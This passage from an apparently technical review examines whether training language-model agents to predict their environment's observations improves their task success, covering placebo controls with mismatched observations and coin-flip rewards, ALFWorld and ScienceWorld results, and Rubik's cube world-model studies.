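The agent-written targets did better than next-observation prediction in every column, and still did better when both methods trained on the same number of target tokens. In a separate test on four environments, training on the agent-written targets raised the overall success rate from 61.1% to 69.3%, while next-observation prediction lowered it to 59.6%.

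Part of the gain comes from the real transitions. When the search for relevant transitions was removed, the ALFWorld success rate after short imitation fell from 24.7% to 19.3%. The agent reached only 14.8% when it was trained on reasoning that a similar model wrote without any transitions. The targets are less grounded than recorded observations because a language model writes them. A panel of three judge models found that the transitions supported the claims in 80% of a sample of targets, and people who checked a smaller sample found this in 70%. The agent therefore learned some false rules, but it still did better than an agent that learned only recorded observations.

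### Why prediction training can ruin an agent and still help later

Supervised training on prediction lowered the ALFWorld success rate of RWML's agent from 13.0% to 2.8%. The same kind of training improved every agent that Zhang and colleagues tested, but they followed it with a full course of expert imitation.

Supervised prediction probably damages the agent because it trains the model to write the environment's reply immediately after an action, with no reasoning. In an agent's transcript, the model normally reasons and chooses the action, and the reply comes from the environment. The weight changes and forgetting in the RWML comparison suggest that supervised prediction also overwrites other skills. Neither RWML nor the Qwen Team's warm-up damaged the agent. Both had the model reason before it predicted, and both used reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen answers the model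 can already write. The method that used agent-authored paragraphs also did little harm, perhaps because those paragraphs resemble the reasoning an agent writes before it acts.

A later training stage can teach the model to act again without erasing what it learned about the environment. After next-observation prediction and short imitation, Cai and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agent solved 49.6% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 28.4% after imitation alone. At that point, the 1.5-billion-parameter agent still did worse than its imitation-only counterpart, and it caught up only after GRPO.

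If GRPO has to repair the damage alone, it may not get enough successes to learn from. Assuming all tasks are equally hard, the chance that a group of eight attempts includes at least one success is about 67% for an agent that solves 13% of its tasks, 20% for one that solves 2.8%, and less than 1% for one that solves 0.1%. RWML's 7-billion-parameter agent recovered from 2.8% to 80.4% with GRPO alone, but the 1.5-billion-parameter agent in the table above reached only 13.2%.

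Joint training avoids this problem because the agent never stops practising its actions. Shrivastava and colleagues also tried switching off the reward term after joint training, then training their best 8-billion-parameter ECHO agent for up to 100 more steps only on predicting the terminal's output after its own commands. Its success rate rose by 3.8 points on tasks like those it had trained on, by 10.0 on unfamiliar Python tasks and by 5.2 on another unfamiliar set, but fell by 3.9 on a third. These are the best results during the extra training, so they probably overstate the benefit. The gains on unfamiliar tasks also required discarding every episode that contained a malformed command. Without this filter, the agent made so many errors that it mainly learned to predict its own failures, much as RWML's weaker model had done with invalid actions.

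## Experiments that replace the true next state with a wrong one

Most of the experiments in the previous section compare an agent that has learned to predict observations with the same agent before that training. A higher score afterwards doesn't show that the agent gained from learning how its environment behaves. Prediction training also gives the model thousands of rounds of practice at reading game transcripts, reasoning before it answers and formatting the answer correctly. It can also change how varied the model's output is. Keeping the training the same but making the observations wrong can control for these effects, much as a placebo does in a drug trial.

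### Four versions of the same agent

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, ran this experiment on RWML, the method that rewards a prediction when its meaning is close to the real observation. They used Qwen2.5-7B, the same model that RWML used for ALFWorld, and compared four conditions:

- No training.
- Training on true observations, with RWML's reward of 1 or 0 for each prediction.
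- Training on mismatched observations. The scoring is the same, but the target is a real observation from a different transition. An agent that opens a fridge might have to "predict" what another agent saw on a shelf.
- Training on coin flips. Each prediction earns 1 or 0 at random.

The three agents were trained with the same prompts, 20,000 ALFWorld transitions, optimiser settings and number of update steps (622). Che and colleagues then had each agent attempt every test task 64 times, and Pass@64 is the share of tasks the agent solved at least once. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 274 tasks. To measure prediction accuracy, they had a judge model grade predictions for 1,200 unseen transitions and told it not to penalise errors in details that nobody could have guessed, such as the contents of a drawer the agent has just opened.

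These are the ALFWorld results when the prompt lists the allowed actions at every step:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Prediction accuracy | Steps with no valid action | Steps spent in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 56.2% | 45.8% | 63.3% | 24.7% |
| True observations | 37.3% | 83.9% | 57.0% | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| Mismatched observations | 34.6% | 83.2% | 27.3% | 14.3% | 2.1% |
| Coin flips | 30.4% | 87.2% | 52.8% | 19.5% | 1.9% |

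Training on true observations raised pass@1 by 25.8 percentage points. Training on mismatched observations raised it by 23.1 points and training on coin flips by 18.9, so correct content accounts for about 3 to 7 points of the gain, depending on the control. Correct content gave no benefit on pass@64, where the coin-flip agent solved nine more tasks than the agent trained on true observations. The mismatched agent predicted observations much worse than the untrained model did but succeeded three times as often.

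Mismatched observations are still real text from ALFWorld, so the model can learn from them which objects exist and what replies look like. The mismatch removes only the link between an action and its outcome. What the model can still learn may be why the agent trained on these observations made the fewest invalid moves.

Coin flips also gave 7 of the 11 points that training on true observations added to prediction accuracy. So in ALFWorld, the model learned rather little from the true targets that it couldn't already work out, which left little room for correct content to improve its actions.

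### Without the list, and in other settings

Che and colleagues expected true observations to matter more when the prompt doesn't list the allowed actions, because the agent then has to write a valid command unaided. Instead, true observations mattered less without the list. The table also includes ScienceWorld, which provides no such list.

| Training | ALFWorld, no list: pass@1 | ALFWorld, no list: pass@64 | ScienceWorld: pass@1 | ScienceWorld: pass@64 | ScienceWorld: prediction accuracy |
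|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% | 36.7% |
| True observations | 9.0% | 52.9% | 1.7% | 11.5% | 71.7% |
| Mismatched observations | 14.5% | 70.8% | 1.1% | 14.5% | 10.1% |
| Coin flips | 14.3% | 74.1% | 1.3% | 16.0% | 33.9% |

In ALFWorld without the list, the agent that learned from true observations had a success rate 21 percentage points lower than the coin-flip agent's. The true-observation agent's commands failed on 65% of steps, compared with 50% for the mismatched agent.

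ScienceWorld is the better test of whether learning to predict helps an agent act, because training on true observations did teach the agent to predict there. That agent's prediction accuracy was 61.6 points above the mismatched agent's, but its pass@1 was only half a point higher. However, every agent failed at least 98% of its attempts, and an agent that weak may be unable to use what it knows. The pass@64 figures are also small, at 32 of 200 tasks for coin flips, 29 for mismatched observations and 23 for true ones.

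Besides reinforcement learning, Che and colleagues tried on-policy self-distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's word probabilities on the student's own predictions. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model whose prompt normally includes the observation that really followed. Che and colleagues gave one teacher the true observation and another a mismatched one. In ALFWorld with the list, the student trained with the true observation reached a pass@1 of 29.3% and a pass@64 of 73.0%, while the other reached 26.7% and 75.6%. Their prediction accuracy differed by 15.3 points. Che and colleagues also cite a similar result in mathematics by Yuki Ichihara and colleagues (2026), where a teacher given the solution to a different problem stayed competitive with one given the right solution.

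The last test used VisualWebArena, where the agent sees screenshots of websites. RWML's reward would need another model there to describe each new screenshot in words, but coin flips don't. Coin-flip training of a 7-billion-parameter vision model raised pass@64 from 34.8% to 39.8% (from 70 to 80 of 201 tasks), which the paper reports as a relative gain of 14.3%. The 95% interval for the gain is 1 to 19 tasks, and pass@1 rose by only 1.2 points. Che and colleagues didn't train an agent on true observations in this setting, so the experiment can't show whether coin flips are an adequate replacement for them.

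### How random rewards could help

Che and colleagues attribute the gains to a change in how the agents choose actions. The trained agents consider more alternatives and get stuck in loops less often.

A judge model labelled 300 reasoning steps from each agent. When given the list of actions, the untrained agent changed its mind, proposing an action and then abandoning it, in 6.0% of steps, compared with 11.7% for both the true-observation and the coin-flip agent. The untrained agent weighed two or more actions in 7.7% of steps, compared with a little over 12% for the other two. People who checked 60 of the steps labelled as changes of mind confirmed only 40.

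The other evidence comes from 710 fixed decision points in ALFWorld. When the agents chose without reasoning first, the trained and untrained ones had similar preferences. When they reasoned first, the three trained agents' choices became more alike and moved away from the untrained agent's. But the trained agents had learned different things about the game. Training on true observations made an agent favour the real outcome over a wrong one much more strongly than training on mismatched observations did.

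The habits changed along with the scores, but this does not show that they caused the gains. In ScienceWorld, coin flips barely reduced looping (from 48.2% of steps to 46.2%), although the agent solved 13 more tasks. In ALFWorld with the list, most of the gain may simply come from having more usable steps. The untrained agent wasted 63% of its steps on actions that the game never carried out, while the coin-flip agent wasted 20%, leaving it more than twice as many usable steps.

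It is still unclear how coin-flip rewards could reduce invalid actions, since on average they favour no answer over any other. The same puzzle first arose in mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable rewards, reports that random rewards raised one Qwen2.5 model's score on a maths test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.

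One proposed explanation is the clipping step in GRPO, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) explains that this limit lets likely tokens gain more probability than unlikely ones. With Che and colleagues' limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Random rewards might therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Other researchers argue that this effect is too small to matter, and that either the test questions had leaked into the Qwen model's training data or stronger models suffer less from random rewards.

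Leaked test questions can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on newly generated problems. The gains also varied widely between runs. When Mao, Yu and colleagues trained the same OLMo model 16 times on randomly rewarded answers, the average gain was 4.5 points, but the best run went from 13.5% to 80%. In another experiment, random rewards helped only if the prompt included instructions for solving a maths problem, and they still helped when random tokens replaced the problem itself. The prompts in Che and colleagues' coin-flip run also included instructions, telling the model to reason step by step about what an action does in a household.

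### Three uninformative rewards, three different results

Che and colleagues estimate uncertainty by resampling the test tasks, but they report no repeated training runs. Two more agents in their appendix give some idea of how much the lack of repeated runs matters. The researchers scored these agents' predictions as usual, then shuffled the scores among the eight answers to each prompt, so the reward, like a coin flip, no longer indicated which answer was better.

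| Reward | With list: pass@1 | With list: pass@64 | No list: pass@1 | No list: pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 30.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% | 74.1% |
| Shuffled scores, true targets | 28.4% | 71.5% | 6.2% | 44.9% |
| Shuffled scores, mismatched targets | 31.7% | 75.5% | 11.2% | 63.1% |
| Unshuffled scores, true targets | 37.3% | 83.9% | 9.0% | 52.9% |

The pass@64 scores for the three uninformative rewards span 16 points with the list and 29 without it, gaps as large as those the audit was meant to explain. Training on true observations improved every score compared with its own shuffled version, by 12 points on pass@64 with the list. Compared with coin flips, it looks useless or harmful on pass@64, so the conclusion depends heavily on which placebo is used as the baseline.

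One likely reason is that the three rewards produce different amounts of training. GRPO learns from a prompt only when its answers receive different rewards. Eight coin flips all agree only once in 128 groups on average, so nearly every prompt updated the coin-flip agent. Shuffling can't create different rewards when all eight predictions passed or all eight failed, so the shuffled runs would have skipped those prompts. Che and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

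### The format-only control

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* included a placebo control in which an agent trained on the same data for the same number of steps but was rewarded only for well-formed output.

| Training | ALFWorld | $\tau^2$-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Reward for format only | 15.1% | 32.2% |
| RWML | 32.6% | 38.8% |

The paper concludes that the gains come from learning to predict, not from seeing more of the environment or from better formatting. On ALFWorld, the two studies report similar success rates for the untrained model (13.0% and 11.5%) and for the model trained on true observations (32.6% and 37.3%). But the placebo added 2 points in one study and 19 in the other.

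The format-only reward may have been too weak a placebo. If 99% of a model's answers are well formed, in 92% of groups all eight answers earn the same reward and the model learns nothing. The paper doesn't report how often the answers were well formed, so this is a guess, but groups with equal rewards can be very common. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of marking episodes in a set of tool-using tasks, a program and a judge model. The two disagreed on 1,147 of 1,152 episodes, yet in 139 of 144 groups the agent would have learned nothing from either, because each gave every episode in the group the same mark.

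The studies differ in other ways too:

| | RWML | Che and colleagues | Has anyone tested whether it matters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who played the recorded episodes | Qwen2.5-7B itself | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model | Only for RWML's main result: 34.4% on standard games with its own episodes, 26.5% with scripted ones |
| Amount of training | 15,813 transitions twice, about 990 updates | 20,000 transitions once, 622 updates | No |
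| Training runs | Three for the main result, no spread given for the control | No repeats reported | No |
| Uninformative reward | Format only | Coin flips and shuffled scores | Neither study tried the other's |
| Model on ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | No difference |
| Scaling of rewards within a group | Divides by the standard deviation | Divides by the standard deviation | No difference |

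Model size and reward scaling are therefore poor explanations for the disagreement on ALFWorld, and the source of the episodes is a better one. An agent that trains on its own episodes learns about the mistakes it actually makes, and a stronger model's episodes contain fewer of them.

RWML's model also seems to have learned more about the game than the audited agent did. Human annotators, who didn't know which model had written each prediction, judged 11% of its ALFWorld predictions correct before training and 67% after. In Che and colleagues' audit, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0%, according to their judge. The two measures aren't comparable, because the annotators required every detail that mattered for the task, while the judge didn't penalize errors in details the model couldn't have guessed. But if the audited agent did learn less, the audit would understate what correct observations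 can do. Repeating the tests with mismatched observations and coin flips on RWML's own data would show whether it does.

### Task rewards and simulators

The audit compared each agent with an untrained model, so each agent's gain includes the general benefits of reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues compared PaW, which adds a prediction loss while the agent trains on task rewards, with a stricter baseline trained on task rewards alone.

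The baseline agent therefore got the same practice, formatting and pressure to avoid invalid actions as PaW, but PaW still did better on ALFWorld and WebShop with both sizes of Qwen2.5. That comparison alone doesn't show whether the observations had to be true, because an extra loss on other text might also have changed the result.

Che and colleagues left out agents that practise inside a separate simulator, where wrong information about outcomes clearly does harm. Mao, Wen and colleagues trained an agent in a simulated WebShop, then continued training from one checkpoint with rewards from either the real shop or the simulator. The agent read simulated pages in both cases. After 30 more updates, it solved 60.0% of 200 test tasks with the real shop's rewards and 51.0% with the simulator's. In another comparison, correcting only the simulator's false successes brought the agent to 60.5%, against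 45.0% with no corrections. Correcting false failures as well gave only 55.0%, but single runs are noisy. Because these experiments changed only the rewards, they concern the simulator's rewards more than the next states it writes.

### Rubik's cubes

Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) make the clearest case that knowing the state helps (*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*). They trained small models from scratch to solve 2×2×2 and 3×3×3 Rubik's cubes. Each model reads a scrambled cube and writes a list of moves. It never sees the cube again, so it has to keep track of the state internally. Some models also learned to predict the colour of every square after each move, either in a separate stage before learning to solve the cube or at the same time.

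After training, Gupta and colleagues fitted simple classifiers, called probes, to read the cube's state from each model's internal activations. They also overwrote that internal state with a different cube's and checked whether the model's next move suited the new cube. The move suited it more often in the models that had learned to predict states, which is evidence that those models rely on the state to choose moves. The audit of language-model agents has no equivalent test.

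The table shows the share of 3×3×3 cubes that each model solved within three moves of the shortest solution, averaged over five runs. Every model trained on half of the data. The last column shows the results after further training with GRPO on the other half.

| Training | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 14.7% | 16.9% |
| States first, then moves | 23.5% | 27.9% |
| States and moves together | 25.7% | 29.6% |

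Gupta and colleagues then trained 41 models of each size that differed only in how much training in state prediction they had received. The more accurately the probes could read the cube's state, the more the model gained from GRPO. The correlation was 0.80 for the small cube but 0.35 for the large one. These correlations rose to 0.94 and 0.84 when the models whose probes did worst were excluded. Gupta and colleagues give reasons for dropping those models but decided to do so after seeing the results.

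More state prediction also meant more training, which is the same confound as in the agent studies. Another experiment partly removes it by dividing a fixed amount of data between predicting states and learning moves. The models did best when about an eighth of the data went to states, so the benefit doesn't come only from more training. But every state in the study was correct, so it can't show what a model would have gained from wrong ones.

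The cube and the household game also differ in the feedback they give. A cube solver that loses track of the state can't recover, because it isn't shown the results of its moves. ALFWorld shows the result of each action before the agent chooses the next one, so the agent can manage without predicting it. If this explains the difference between the findings, correct content should matter most where an agent must commit to several actions before seeing any result, but neither study tested that.

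### How far the audit reaches

Che and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter models from only one family, Qwen2.5, and random rewards have helped other families less in mathematics. They compared true and wrong observations in two text worlds, and tested the agents straight after prediction training, without the stage of task rewards that usually follows. RWML's best ALFWorld result comes after that stage, and the audit doesn't show whether wrong observations would have worked as well. Being able to solve a wide range of tasks before that stage might itself help an agent, since GRPO can't learn from a task that the agent never solves.

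The audit doesn't cover planners or simulators either. Both use the predictions, so a wrong one can directly change what the agent does or learns. The prompted ALFWorld simulator that accepted the verb "put" caused harm this way.

No direct reply or replication seems to have appeared between the audit's publication in September 2026 and early December. A useful replication would repeat each condition several times, train on the agent's own episodes, match the number of groups that produce an update, and then continue training with task rewards.
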